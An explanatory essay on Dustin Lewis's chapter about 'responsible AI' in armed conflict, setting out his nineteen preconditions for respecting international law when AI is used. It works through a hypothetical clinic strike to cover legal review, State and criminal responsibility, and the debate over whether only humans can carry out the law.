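# Dustin Lewis on "Responsible AI" in War and the Preconditions for Respecting International Law

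## The chapter, its author and the law it relies on

Dustin A. Lewis's *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* (2022) is a book chapter about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in armed conflict and the international law that governs it. It is chapter 28 of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a volume by lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists that Cambridge University Press published online in October 2022. Governments, alliances and companies use the phrase "responsible AI" for their mostly non-binding commitments on how they will develop and use the technology. Lewis asks the more basic question of what has to hold, among the people who use an AI tool in war and the people who later judge that use, before a State can respect international law at all. He sets out nineteen such preconditions, which rest on the claim that only humans can carry out the law.

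Lewis uses "respecting" the law to mean mainly two things, applying and observing it and making it possible to hold someone responsible for a breach. The second is more demanding, because an army that kept within the rules by luck, using a system whose workings nobody could reconstruct afterwards, would still fall short. He criticizes the phrase "responsible AI" only mildly. He notes that it is not a term of art in international law, "at least not yet", and suggests that anyone who defines it for war should take into account the preconditions for respecting the law.

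Lewis is research director of Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC) and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He earlier worked in chambers at the International Criminal Court and as a project manager and technical lead at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, according to his SIPRI profile, *Dustin A. Lewis*. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Mr. Dustin A. Lewis* also lists his work on subjects other than AI, including how armed conflicts legally end, the protection of medical care, and what a State's silence means when another State uses force. He has continued to work on AI since 2022, most visibly in a January 2025 paper with Hannah Sweeney on "cognitive agency", which he and his colleague Naz Modirzadeh have used in teaching, as Harvard Law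 School reported.

### The rules on conduct

Lewis starts from international law because, he argues, it is the only binding framework that States have agreed to for regulating acts and omissions in armed conflict. National laws differ between countries, and whoever owns a corporate code or ethics policy can rewrite it. His argument does not imply that international law works well, since States can break rules they have agreed to be bound by.

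The law the chapter relies on comes from treaties, custom (rules that bind States because States follow them and regard them as law) and general principles. Several fields of law may apply to the same war, including human rights law, refugee law and the rules on when a State may resort to force. The main field governing conduct during the fighting is international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict or the laws of war. It covers detention and humanitarian relief as well as combat.

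IHL bans some weapons outright, such as poison, chemical weapons and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. For most others, what matters is how a party uses them. The rules that come up most often are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949:

- **Distinction** (Article 48). Parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
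- **Proportionality** (Article 51). Parties may not launch an attack if the civilian death, injury and damage they should expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions** (Article 57). Parties must take constant care to spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

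Nobody can apply these rules by measurement alone, because lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the phrase "becomes apparent" presupposes someone who can notice.

In *International legal regulation*, an article for the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, Lewis (2020) examined what two of these provisions would require of an operation that uses AI. He derived six "specific attributes" from Article 48. It must be possible to discern civilians, combatants, civilian objects and military objectives, to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. He derived ten more from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, starting with the ability to call the attack off and ending with the capability to evaluate whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. He argued that if a use of AI lacks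 even one of these attributes, nobody can properly apply legal responsibility to it, and it may be impermissible for that reason.

### Who answers for a breach

Lawyers call the rules on conduct "primary" rules. The law of State responsibility is a set of "secondary" rules that determine when a State has committed a wrongful act and what it then owes. Lewis organizes these rules under four concepts: attribution, breach, circumstances precluding wrongfulness (excuses) and consequences. Similar rules apply to international organizations such as the United Nations and NATO.

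Attribution is the legal step of treating a person's conduct as a State's. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt explains it in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). A State's conduct includes that of its organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In Schmitt's example, a military cyber unit uses autonomous software, and the operation is the State's act even if the unit could not have foreseen what the software would do. Foreseeability matters at the next step, which is deciding whether the State breached an obligation. Autonomy can make it harder to find out who was behind an operation, but Schmitt thinks it does not make attribution harder as a matter of law, because the legal link is between the State and the people who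 conducted the operation.

If there is a breach and no excuse, the State has two main obligations. It must stop the act if it is still going on, with assurances that it will not happen again where circumstances call for them, and it must make full reparation for the injury. In the 2020 article, Lewis considered a series of attacks in which machine learning helps to pick and rank the targets. For the State to meet its duty to stop, someone has to be able to tell whether the first attack was a breach and whether the later ones continue it. He inferred that the use of such a system may need to be open to outside legal scrutiny, and that people must be able to reconstruct its inputs, functions and outputs, and who adopted them.

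Individuals can be held responsible separately under criminal law. The 1998 Rome Statute (the ICC Statute) gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. The court tries only natural persons, so it cannot try a State or a piece of software. A conviction requires the prohibited conduct (the "material elements"), a guilty state of mind (the "mental elements") and a recognized mode of responsibility, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime or, for commanders and other superiors, bearing responsibility for what subordinates did.

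AI most obviously complicates the mental elements. Unless otherwise provided, the Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building because a machine-learning system has wrongly labelled it a defended military objective. The officer meant to hit the building but may not have known what it was. Lewis discussed a similar strike in 2020 and concluded that individual responsibility cannot attach if the technology gives no means of discerning whether the building is defended and whether it is a military objective. He left open how far people can use AI and still have the intent and knowledge the Statute requires.

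In the 2022 chapter, Lewis calls it "well established" that international law contains standard assumptions about the responsibility of States and organizations, but says only that it arguably does for individual criminal responsibility. His lists leave out organized armed groups, although IHL binds them too. The 2020 article had suggested that, because IHL applies equally to all parties to a conflict, a list made for States and individuals might also apply to an armed group, with the necessary changes.

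### What counts as AI, and which uses

No treaty on armed conflict defines AI, and Lewis warns of "terminological inflation", the habit of calling things AI that meet no recognized definition of it. His own definition is still broad. He offers it as a non-expert in the science and adapts it from his 2019 post on the legal review of weapons. He describes AI science as developing a computational understanding of intelligent behaviour. Researchers work out the structures and processes of cognition, design ways to represent and reason about things, and then build models, algorithms or systems that embody that understanding. The methods may be logical, probabilistic or statistical, so the definition covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

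The definition covers programs that are decades old. One of Lewis's examples is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the United States used in connection with the Gulf War of 1990–91 to schedule the transport of supplies and personnel. Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns weapons that choose targets, but Lewis also wants to discuss logistics, detention, ships and humanitarian relief. He calls all of these uses the "employment of an AI-related tool or technique".

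Detention is perhaps the best argument for such a broad scope. Armed forces could use AI to set priorities for patrols, rate the threat a person poses, and help decide whom to detain and when to release them. Lewis cites, as a possible forerunner, reports that Israeli authorities filtered social-media data with algorithms to prevent attacks by Palestinians, leading to more than 200 arrests. He adds that it is unclear whether the technology was AI. The law on detention has little to do with targeting. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, for instance, a party may need "imperative reasons of security" to detain someone, and software can only use data as a proxy for such reasons. Outsiders struggle to find out which data a military has chosen. Lewis calls this a "double black box" because the system is technically hard to understand and the armed forces are secretive about it.

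The preconditions must fit both a transport scheduler and a target-recognition system, so they cannot be very detailed about either, as Lewis concedes. He describes his account as broad-brush and far from comprehensive, and expects that a closer look at particular actors, conflicts or tools may turn up more preconditions, "perhaps numerous" ones. He also notes that he worked mainly from English-language material. He qualifies most of the preconditions with "arguably", and ends each list by concluding that, if the premises are valid, the absence of any one of these preconditions may rule out respect for the law.

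### From "war algorithms" to "responsible AI"

Much of this was in place by 2016, when Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh proposed the term "war algorithm" in *War-Algorithm Accountability*. It covers any algorithm that is written in computer code, carried out by a constructed system and able to operate in relation to armed conflict. They were trying to get around a stalled debate in which states and commentators argued over "autonomous weapon systems" without agreeing on what these were. That label also excluded everything except weapons. The components are modular, and PILAC wrote in the report's summary that a focus on weapons alone might defeat attempts to regulate them. In PHAP's *War algorithms and international law*, an interview from the same year for an association of humanitarian professionals, Lewis mentioned uses in guarding detainees, controlling crowds in occupied territory, performing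 remote surgery and allocating food and water.

The 2016 report examined accountability through State responsibility, individual responsibility for international crimes, and "scrutiny governance". The last of these covered independent monitoring, codes of conduct, the design of the technology and self-regulation by technologists, none of which depends on finding anyone liable. The 2022 chapter has no separate list for scrutiny governance, and it treats outside scrutiny as the work of people who apply international law to a State's conduct. This makes its argument tighter but narrower than the report's.

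A $280,000 grant, which Hwang announced in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*, paid for a two-year research program by Modirzadeh and Lewis. The 2020 article came out of the Harvard project on war algorithms, while States were deadlocked in UN talks over whether autonomous weapons needed new law. Lewis proposed that States on both sides of that dispute write down what they thought necessary for applying responsibility. His examples were attributes that a use of AI must have, such as someone being able to discern, cancel or reconstruct particular aspects of that use. He did not settle how far a machine might help with the judgements themselves.

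The next version, Lewis's chapter "Preconditions for Applying International Law to Autonomous Cyber Capabilities", opens each of its lists with the premise that humans are the law's agents. It begins on page 106 of the volume that Liivoja and Väljataga edited for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Lewis acknowledges in the first footnote of the 2022 chapter that it "reproduces certain text from" this earlier one. Both chapters list eight preconditions for the people acting for a State or organization, six for outsiders and five for the International Criminal Court, in the same order and often in the same sentences.

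The subject changed most. In 2021 Lewis wrote about software that runs on instructions given in advance, with little or no human interaction during the operation, whether in war or in peace. In 2022 he wrote about AI in general, but only in armed conflict. He replaced "satisfactory application" of international law with "respecting" it, though he barely changed the underlying definition. He added the material on military uses, secrecy and the UN talks, and included commanders among his examples of the people involved. He left out his 2021 remark that the preconditions are "by and large generic" and might suit other complex systems too. That generality explains why he could adapt them so easily from cyber operations to AI, but it also means that little in them derives from anything peculiar to AI.

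Lewis slightly changed the wording of his most important premise between 2021 and 2022. In 2021 he wrote that the exercise and implementation of international law may not rest, even partly, with artificial agents. In 2022 he applied this only to the "primary" exercise and implementation. He may only have been tidying the wording, since the conclusion of the 2021 chapter already called humans the "(at least primary)" legal agents. But the added word leaves room for software in a supporting role, which the body of the earlier chapter, read literally, did not.

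## The nineteen preconditions, step by step

For Lewis, people respect international law when they observe it, apply its rules to a particular use of AI in a way that fits each rule's object and purpose, and make it possible to hold someone responsible for a breach. He divides these people into three groups. The first acts for the State or international organization that uses the AI, and may include software engineers and legal advisers as well as operators and commanders. The second group are outsiders who try to ensure that the State respects the law, such as another government's lawyers or the judges in a case between two States. The third applies the ICC Statute to individuals, and includes the court's prosecutors, defence counsel, registrar and judges.

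Each group has its own list, and the lists overlap a good deal. The table arranges them by task and keeps Lewis's numbering.

| What humans must do | For the State using the AI | Outsiders | Applying the ICC Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the law themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiently understand the tool's performance and effects | 2 | | |
| Discern that the conduct took place | | 2 | 2 |
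| Connect the conduct to a State or person | part of 7 | 3 | 3 (with jurisdiction) |
| Discern which law applies | 3 | 4 | |
| Assess legality before the use | 4 | | |
| Impose legal limits before and during the use | 5 | | |
| Assess legality after the use | 6 | | |
| Assess violations and responsibility for them | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Help to bring about responsibility and its consequences | 8 | 6 | 5 |

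These are tasks for people, but they also have implications for the technology. If outsiders must attribute a use of AI to a State, for example, that use must be attributable. Lewis lists five such properties in his conclusion, where he says humans must be able to administer, discern, attribute, understand and assess a use of AI. A tool may lack one of these properties because of its design or how an army sets it up. Even a simple, transparent program is hard to assess if, for instance, someone has switched off its logs.

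### The people who use the system

In a hypothetical case, an air force uses a decision-support system, which is software that informs a decision a human formally takes. The system ranks the buildings in a town by how likely each is to be a military objective, using drone images, phone signals and a database of protected sites. An officer approves a strike on the building ranked fourth. The building turns out to house a clinic that moved there three weeks earlier and that IHL specially protects.

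Humans must carry out the law themselves (no. 1), so the officer may consult the ranking but must make the legal judgement whether the building is a military objective. If the air force had sent every building above a certain score straight to its pilots, the score would have replaced that judgement.

The State's people must also sufficiently understand the tool's performance and effects (no. 2). Lewis wants them to understand the tool in the circumstances of the particular use and as part of a "socio-technical system" (the software together with the people, data and procedures around it). He stresses dependencies, and in the example the ranking depends on the database. Anyone who knew that the air force updated the database once a month would know, without having to follow the model's mathematics, that it could miss a clinic that had moved three weeks ago.

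Lewis gives no threshold for "sufficiently". The rest of his list suggests that people understand enough if they can review the use beforehand, set the right limits and work out afterwards what happened. But this does not settle who has to understand. Lewis refers to the State's "human agents" collectively, and an engineer may have known about the monthly updates when the officer did not. On a generous reading, the State's people understood the system, but on a stricter one the precondition failed because the person who approved the strike did not.

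They must then work out which law binds the State (no. 3), for instance whether it has joined Additional Protocol I or is bound only by customary law.

### Legal review before use

Before the use begins, humans must assess whether it would be lawful (no. 4). The use may go ahead only if it passes this assessment, and only under the conditions on which it passed. The closest existing treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

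Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that some decision-support systems need this review as "means of warfare", even though a human takes the final decision. The term covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan puts Israel's Gospel system in this category because it identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets for human analysts to vet. The air force's ranking system would also qualify, but software for mapping terrain or navigating would not. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and does so as a matter of policy. Lewis's precondition is broader because it also covers detention and logistics, and it applies to each planned use as well as the tool.

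A reviewer would have trouble assessing the ranking system. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly luck. The training data may be incomplete or biased. A system that keeps learning may change after the tests, and an enemy may tamper with the system or disguise objects to fool it. If the technical experts cannot resolve these concerns, Buchan thinks the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as allowing only defensive use or requiring direct human control at all times. If conditions are not enough, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

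Even a thorough review cannot establish that a future strike will be lawful, because distinction and proportionality depend on facts that the commander usually knows best. Buchan therefore wants reviews to inform commanders. He imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist. For the ranking system, a useful checklist item would have been to compare the protected-sites database with current reports on the day of the strike.

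Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), propose that the legal review cover the targeting rules when a system makes targeting-law assessments autonomously. They also recommend Germany's approach to cyber tools, where legal review takes place alongside operational planning. This is closer to what Lewis has in mind than a single review at the time of purchase.

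Views differ on when to repeat a review. Buchan would require a new one after a material change to the system or to the State's legal obligations, whereas Australia's guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life. The difference matters for software that engineers update every week. Lewis discussed the problem in Kyiv in April 2026, at an expert exchange convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to HLS PILAC, he also introduced a structured tool, still in development, for analysing how humans continue to carry out specific IHL obligations when they use AI.

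More than 170 States have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. A State without a formal procedure could still meet Lewis's precondition if a legal adviser assessed each planned use. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers in the field would always have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI.

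### During and after the strike

Humans must impose the limits that the law requires before and during the use, and revise them if the circumstances or the system's dependencies materially change (no. 5). Suppose the clinic moved into the building only after the operation had begun, and a ground patrol reported it. If nobody acted on the report, this precondition was not met, however good the earlier review was. Lewis says that people may need to monitor, suspend or cancel a use to the extent, "if any", that the law requires, so he does not insist that someone watch the system throughout. For attacks, the duty to cancel or suspend will often require monitoring.

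After the strike, the State's people must assess whether it complied with the law (no. 6), which means finding out who did what, under what conditions, and whether the system performed as they had expected. If no one recorded the system's inputs, they may be unable to do so. The database may have been out of date, the software may have misread an image, or the officer may have overridden a low score, and each explanation points to a different person and a different remedy. Lewis (2020) called the ability to trace such facts "reconstructability", and wanted it before and during the system's use as well as afterwards.

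Next, they must assess any suspected violation and the State's responsibility for it (no. 7). Missing records make it much harder to decide whether there was a breach. They are less of a problem for attribution, because the air force is an organ of the State whatever its software did.

Lawyers might disagree about whether there was a breach even with complete records. In a special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* on autonomous weapons, Abhimanyu Jain argues that a State does not violate the ban on attacking protected targets if it hits one through a reasonable and honest mistake. Gaeta and Bo, the issue's guest editors, are not fully persuaded. They reply in their *Introduction* that the wording of the ban does not allow for mistakes, and that error is not among the circumstances that excuse a State's wrongful act. Lewis's precondition is compatible with both views,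 since it requires only that humans make the assessment.

If there was a breach and no excuse, the State's own people must help hold it responsible (no. 8), which may mean stopping the conduct and making reparation. This is demanding because they belong to the institution that bombed the clinic.

### Outsiders

Outsiders have to do much of the same work with less information. They must discern that the relevant conduct took place (no. 2), attribute it to the State (no. 3), identify the applicable law (no. 4), assess possible violations (no. 5) and help to bring about responsibility (no. 6).

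If nobody outside the air force ever learns of the ranking system, the requirement to discern the use of AI has, on a literal reading, failed. Another government could still see that a clinic had been hit, attribute the bombing to the State and perhaps show that it was unlawful, as it could with any other bombing. But it would have more trouble getting the State to prevent a repetition. If the air force is still choosing targets with the same outdated database, a promise to retrain one officer will not be enough, and outsiders who do not know about the database cannot ask for anything better. Secrecy about AI therefore seems to hinder enforcement of the duty to stop a wrongful act more than it hinders the finding that one occurred. Lewis does not rank the preconditions in this way.

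Confidential disclosure of the information to outsiders might be enough, because Lewis counts private communications between governments among the ways a State may incur responsibility. Coalitions make the outsiders' task harder, because they might have to attribute conduct to both States if an ally had helped to run the ranking system. Lewis raised this situation in 2020.

### The ICC and the officer's state of mind

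The people who apply the ICC Statute must identify conduct attributable to a natural person (no. 2) and determine whether the court has jurisdiction (no. 3). They must then decide whether the conduct meets the material and mental elements of a crime, through a recognized mode of responsibility (no. 4), and help impose a penalty if it does (no. 5).

A prosecution over the clinic would probably fail on the mental element. The ruined building proves neither the intent nor the knowledge that Article 30 of the Statute normally requires. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes concerning the decision to attack almost always depend on conduct rather than results. The prosecutor would have to show that the officer meant to attack a protected building, but the officer believed it was a command post.

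The officer's knowledge that the system made mistakes might not help the prosecutor. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani (2025) reads Article 30, in light of the court's Katanga case, as excluding recklessness and the mere acceptance of a risk. The ICC's standard is stricter here than some others. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) described a wider requirement that war crimes be "willful", which for some violations includes recklessness. She still expected autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thought that nobody should be criminally liable in such cases.

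To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that one recommendation in twenty is wrong, that errors are independent, and that the officer approves a hundred strikes. The chance of a wrong target is 5 percent for any single strike, but the chance of at least one in the campaign is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. The officer could be almost certain that the campaign would hit a wrong building and still believe, each time, that this building was a lawful target. What the officer "knew" therefore depends a great deal on whether a judge considers the single strike or the whole campaign.

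Under Lewis's fourth precondition, judges must be able to evaluate whether the officer had the required intent and knowledge, but they do not have to find that the officer did. If good evidence shows an honest mistake and the court acquits, all five preconditions can still hold. They may not hold if nobody can establish what the officer saw on the screen. The ICC list therefore mainly concerns the court's ability to judge a case. It does not remove the worry that AI will lead to unlawful deaths for which no individual is criminally responsible.

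Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate this worry, because humans also make targeting mistakes without criminal intent, and he expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate. Marta Bo's reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), disputes his comparison. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) suggests that AI makes the problem worse, because its behaviour is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users can remain ignorant of the risks to protected people and places even after an earlier incident has caused civilian casualties. The officer might approve a strike on a school the following week and truthfully say that no one knew why the system had picked the clinic. A proper investigation after the first strike (no. 6 on the State's list) would make that plea much less convincing.

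Some lawyers look for responsibility beyond the officer. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject strict liability and want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to decision-support systems. Under the ICC Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes they should have known about, even if they did not know. But forces under the commander's control must have committed those crimes, so if the officer committed no crime, the commander may have nothing to answer for. In the special issue, Bo considers the responsibility of people who fail to stop an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. Her approach works best when someone can supervise the weapon and intervene.

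In his own contribution to that issue, *War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Lewis acknowledges that conduct and intent are hard to attribute when a weapon is autonomous, and calls for more detailed legal analysis. He also separates three ideas that people often treat as one when they speak of an "accountability gap". Responsibility means either a State's responsibility for a wrongful act or an individual's for a war crime. He uses liability for three further legal concepts that apply to States. Accountability is broader and only partly legal. It means that someone has to explain the conduct, and may face political, legal, social or other consequences if the explanation is missing or insufficient. In the clinic example, an acquittal of the officer would therefore not settle the State's responsibility, and people could still demand an explanation from the air force.

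### How much the lists prove

Lewis presents his premises as arguable and says only that a missing precondition "may be preclusive" of an element of respect for international law. He does not claim that a State must meet every precondition to respect the law when it uses AI. So the lists alone are not enough to infer, from the air force's lack of records, that it broke international law. That inference would also need a specific rule that required the records, or a rule that the air force broke because it lacked them.

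The preconditions are not sufficient either. The air force could meet all eight and still bomb the clinic unlawfully. The last two are included because breaches happen.

Some of the preconditions are hard to deny because they follow almost directly from Lewis's definition of respecting the law. If respecting the law includes making it possible to hold someone responsible, then humans have to help bring that responsibility about. Likewise, observing the law largely means imposing the limits it requires. A critic could more easily dispute the claims that only humans may carry out the law, that they must understand the tool, and that outsiders must be able to discover its use.

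The lists also fit armed groups less well than States and international organizations. Lewis has no separate list for armed groups. If one had used the ranking system, the ICC list could still apply to its members, since they are natural persons. The other two lists depend on rules about attribution, breach and reparation that lawyers developed for States and international organizations, and Lewis acknowledged in 2020 that international law may address the responsibility of armed groups less comprehensively. Anyone seeking reparation for the clinic would first have to establish what the group itself owed.

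## Whether only humans can carry out the law, and what they must understand

In 2022 Lewis relied mainly on two official documents to support the premise that only humans can carry out the law. Switzerland had written in a 2016 working paper that the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols were "undoubtedly conceived with States and individual humans as agents". The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". Neither document gives the premise much support. The Swiss statement concerns what the drafters had in mind, and the American one denies that weapons have duties but leaves open how much of the work of complying a person may hand over to software.

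### The fuller case of 2025

Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, argue that only natural persons can "administer" a State's obligations under IHL. They reason that a State is a legal entity and can act only through people. The UN's International Law Commission treated this as elementary in its commentary on State responsibility, writing that an act of a State must involve some human action or omission. Attribution also requires a person acting for the State. If an AI system did something in war that nobody could trace to such a person, the law would have no way to hold the State responsible. Lewis and Sweeney infer that a State cannot perform an IHL obligation by relying solely on such a system.

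Lewis and Sweeney also show that governments express this view. In August 2024 ten States, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, wrote in a joint paper on autonomous weapons that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". Seven European States wrote that year that individual responsibility can never pass to machines. Russia said that responsibility rests with the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. They found no State that expressly disagreed, although their assistants also searched in French, Spanish, Chinese and Russian.

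Notably, the United States and Russia agree on this much. But most of these statements concern who is responsible for a machine, and a government could accept that a commander is always responsible while letting the machine decide almost everything. The wording of Additional Protocol I may be better evidence, because it addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Lewis and Sweeney read as meaning natural persons. That wording covers only attacks, however, and they make their claim about every IHL obligation.

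### Whether silence amounts to a rule

Lewis and Sweeney themselves raise the most obvious objection, which is that the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1977 Additional Protocols did not decide to exclude artificial agents, because no State could have used one. An assumption shared only for lack of an alternative is poor evidence of a rule, and States often presume that they may do what no rule forbids. Lewis and Sweeney reply that the existing position arguably holds until States set out to change it, but they concede that the lack of contrary evidence does not prove that States have accepted the premise.

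Nonhumans can have legal status. Corporations have it, some legal systems have extended it to rivers, and an Argentine court recognized a puma as a subject of rights. Lewis and Sweeney regard these as special cases and found no case in which an AI system had acquired legal rights or duties. Even in the American lawsuits over insurers that used AI to help deny claims, they found no defendant arguing that the AI was a legal person.

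In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, partly because current models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. They compare this step to the invention of corporate personhood. Because they acknowledge that it would be a significant shift, their proposal is consistent with Lewis's description of current law, but it counts against any stronger claim that a machine could never have legal duties.

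### Whether a State answers for its AI anyway

Lewis and Sweeney's worry about a gap in responsibility looks weaker beside the work of two scholars at the Asser Institute in The Hague, who both conclude that States already answer for their military AI. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, agrees that attribution requires human conduct. She adds that the conduct must have contributed to the breach, and she looks for it in different places depending on the system:

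- A soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the scene. The soldier's own conduct is enough.
- An air-defence system fires automatically. The operator could abort in theory but has very little time or information, so the conduct that matters is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits.
- A decision-support system recommends targets. If the operator cannot genuinely assess the recommendations, it is safer to rely on the conduct of those who chose to adopt and deploy the system.
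- A future system acts beyond human control. The link to any person may be too weak.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result more directly, since she thinks State responsibility requires no proof of causation. She imagines a military base with an automated gun system. Civilians carrying machetes for protection flee a night attack on a nearby village, and the system misidentifies them as attackers. If it fires without human approval, the State is responsible because the commander, who is an organ of the State, chose to use a weapon that would attack without properly verifying the target.

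On both accounts, a person who switches on a machine is normally the human link. This supports Lewis and Sweeney's description of the law, but it also means that attribution constrains States very little. A State could delegate nearly all of its targeting to machines and still be responsible for the results through a commander. Any legal limit on delegation therefore has to come from what the law requires that commander to do.

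Boutin and Pacholska disagree about whether States should treat future fully autonomous weapons as their "agents". Pacholska thinks it unfair to blame a commander if a weapon passed its legal review, was used in the kind of combat for which the army had tested it, and still malfunctioned. She suggests that States treat such weapons as agents and take direct responsibility for them. She relies on an early case about the United Nations, in which the International Court of Justice described an agent as "any person through whom it acts". Extending "person" to a weapon is a stretch, but she presents the idea as future law and denies that it would give machines moral agency. Boutin considers a similar approach and advises against it, because it would support the view that AI can be a legal person. If States adopted Pacholska's proposal, they could be responsible for a machine's conduct without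 any human link, and Lewis and Sweeney would lose one of their main arguments.

### Noll's objection

Gregor Noll, whose 2019 essay Lewis cites in a footnote without answering, doubts that law can govern algorithmic warfare at all. As Kendall (2019) explains in *Law's Ends*, Noll sees a law as a written command, external to the people it addresses. It takes effect when they study it, interpret it and comply, which requires consciousness and judgement. Computer code also consists of commands, but they act on the world without anyone taking them in. Noll concludes that nobody can bring AI within the legal order, and that an autonomous weapon subject to external law would no longer be autonomous.

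Noll shares Lewis's belief that law needs human minds, but draws a much bleaker conclusion from it. Lewis could answer that the law has always applied to the people who use weapons, including landmines, rather than to the weapons themselves. This is a good answer as long as those people can still judge what they are doing. But Noll is also concerned about the computational thinking behind weapons that fire by themselves. He believes this thinking leaves no room for human judgement. Kendall adds that these technologies divide time into intervals too short for people to perceive. An officer might formally make every decision and still have no real opportunity to judge.

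That is partly an empirical matter, and Noll is wary of the usual promises about it. Gordon (2021), in *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War*, applies Noll's caution to Robert Work, vice-chairman of a US commission on AI, who called it a "moral imperative" to pursue the hypothesis that AI weapons would do humanitarian good. Noll points out that nobody can test this in a parallel universe. He is right about wars as a whole, but armies can still compare how often people and machines make mistakes on narrower tasks.

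### Administering a duty and executing its tasks

Lewis and Sweeney accept that AI might perform some of the mental tasks that IHL demands better than people do, but argue that this would not make it capable of carrying out the law. They distinguish *executing* a task, such as estimating how many civilians are near a target, from *administering* the obligation the task belongs to. To administer an obligation, a person with authority to act for the State must be aware of it, intend in good faith to perform it, and ensure that someone or something executes each task to a sufficient standard. Lewis and Sweeney call this "cognitive agency", a new term for what they maintain is an existing requirement.

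The distinction changed Lewis's position, or at least his wording. In 2022 he wrote that the primary exercise of international law may not rest "partly or wholly" with artificial agents. In 2025 he and Sweeney left open whether AI may execute a required task "partly or wholly". The two statements are consistent if the "primary" exercise of the law means what he now calls administering it. He and Sweeney even suggest that people ought, in some circumstances, to use well-validated AI if it gives them better information about civilians.

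This makes the premise easier to defend but less restrictive for States. Lewis and Sweeney expect some States to reserve every task for humans and others to allow extensive reliance on AI, and they do not choose between these positions. How much the premise restricts States then depends almost entirely on how much a human must do to count as administering an obligation.

### The eight tasks of a proportionality judgement

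Lewis and Sweeney illustrate the approach with the rule of proportionality, which they break down into eight tasks:

1. Gather information about civilians in the area at the relevant time.
2. Gather information about civilian objects there.
3. Gather information about the concrete and direct military advantage of the attack, and evaluate it.
4. Consider whether the information is good enough in the circumstances.
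5. Work out the civilian harm to expect.
6. Judge how much harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage.
7. Compare the expected harm with the advantage in light of that judgement.
8. Refrain from any attack that may be excessive.

Suppose a commander is considering a strike on an ammunition store beside an apartment block, and has software that estimates the number of residents from phone signals. The software can most obviously help with gathering information and predicting harm. But if it counts 12 people when there are 30, because young children and many elderly people carry no phone, the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage will be wrong, however carefully the commander makes it.

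The commander has a chance to catch the error in the fourth task. To decide whether the figure of 12 is reliable, someone has to know that the software counts phones. Cognitive agency therefore seems to require much the same knowledge as the 2022 precondition that humans "sufficiently understand" the tool. The information must also meet a fairly high standard. International criminal tribunals have asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, and some military manuals require the "best possible" intelligence.

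Deciding what would be excessive is a value judgement, and Lewis and Sweeney treat it as part of cognitive agency. A model trained on past strikes could predict what earlier commanders would have accepted, but that would not show they were right. Headquarters could fix a limit in advance, for example ten civilian deaths for any ammunition store. A human would then have made a judgement, but without knowing how much the particular store matters. The rule concerns the advantage a party anticipates from each attack, so a general limit can be at most a guide.

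Lewis and Sweeney say that a commander who approves the strike simply because the software recommends it is arguably not exercising cognitive agency, because the approval lacks an adequate "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". Under their definition, the commander has not ensured that anyone, or anything, carried out the eight tasks properly.

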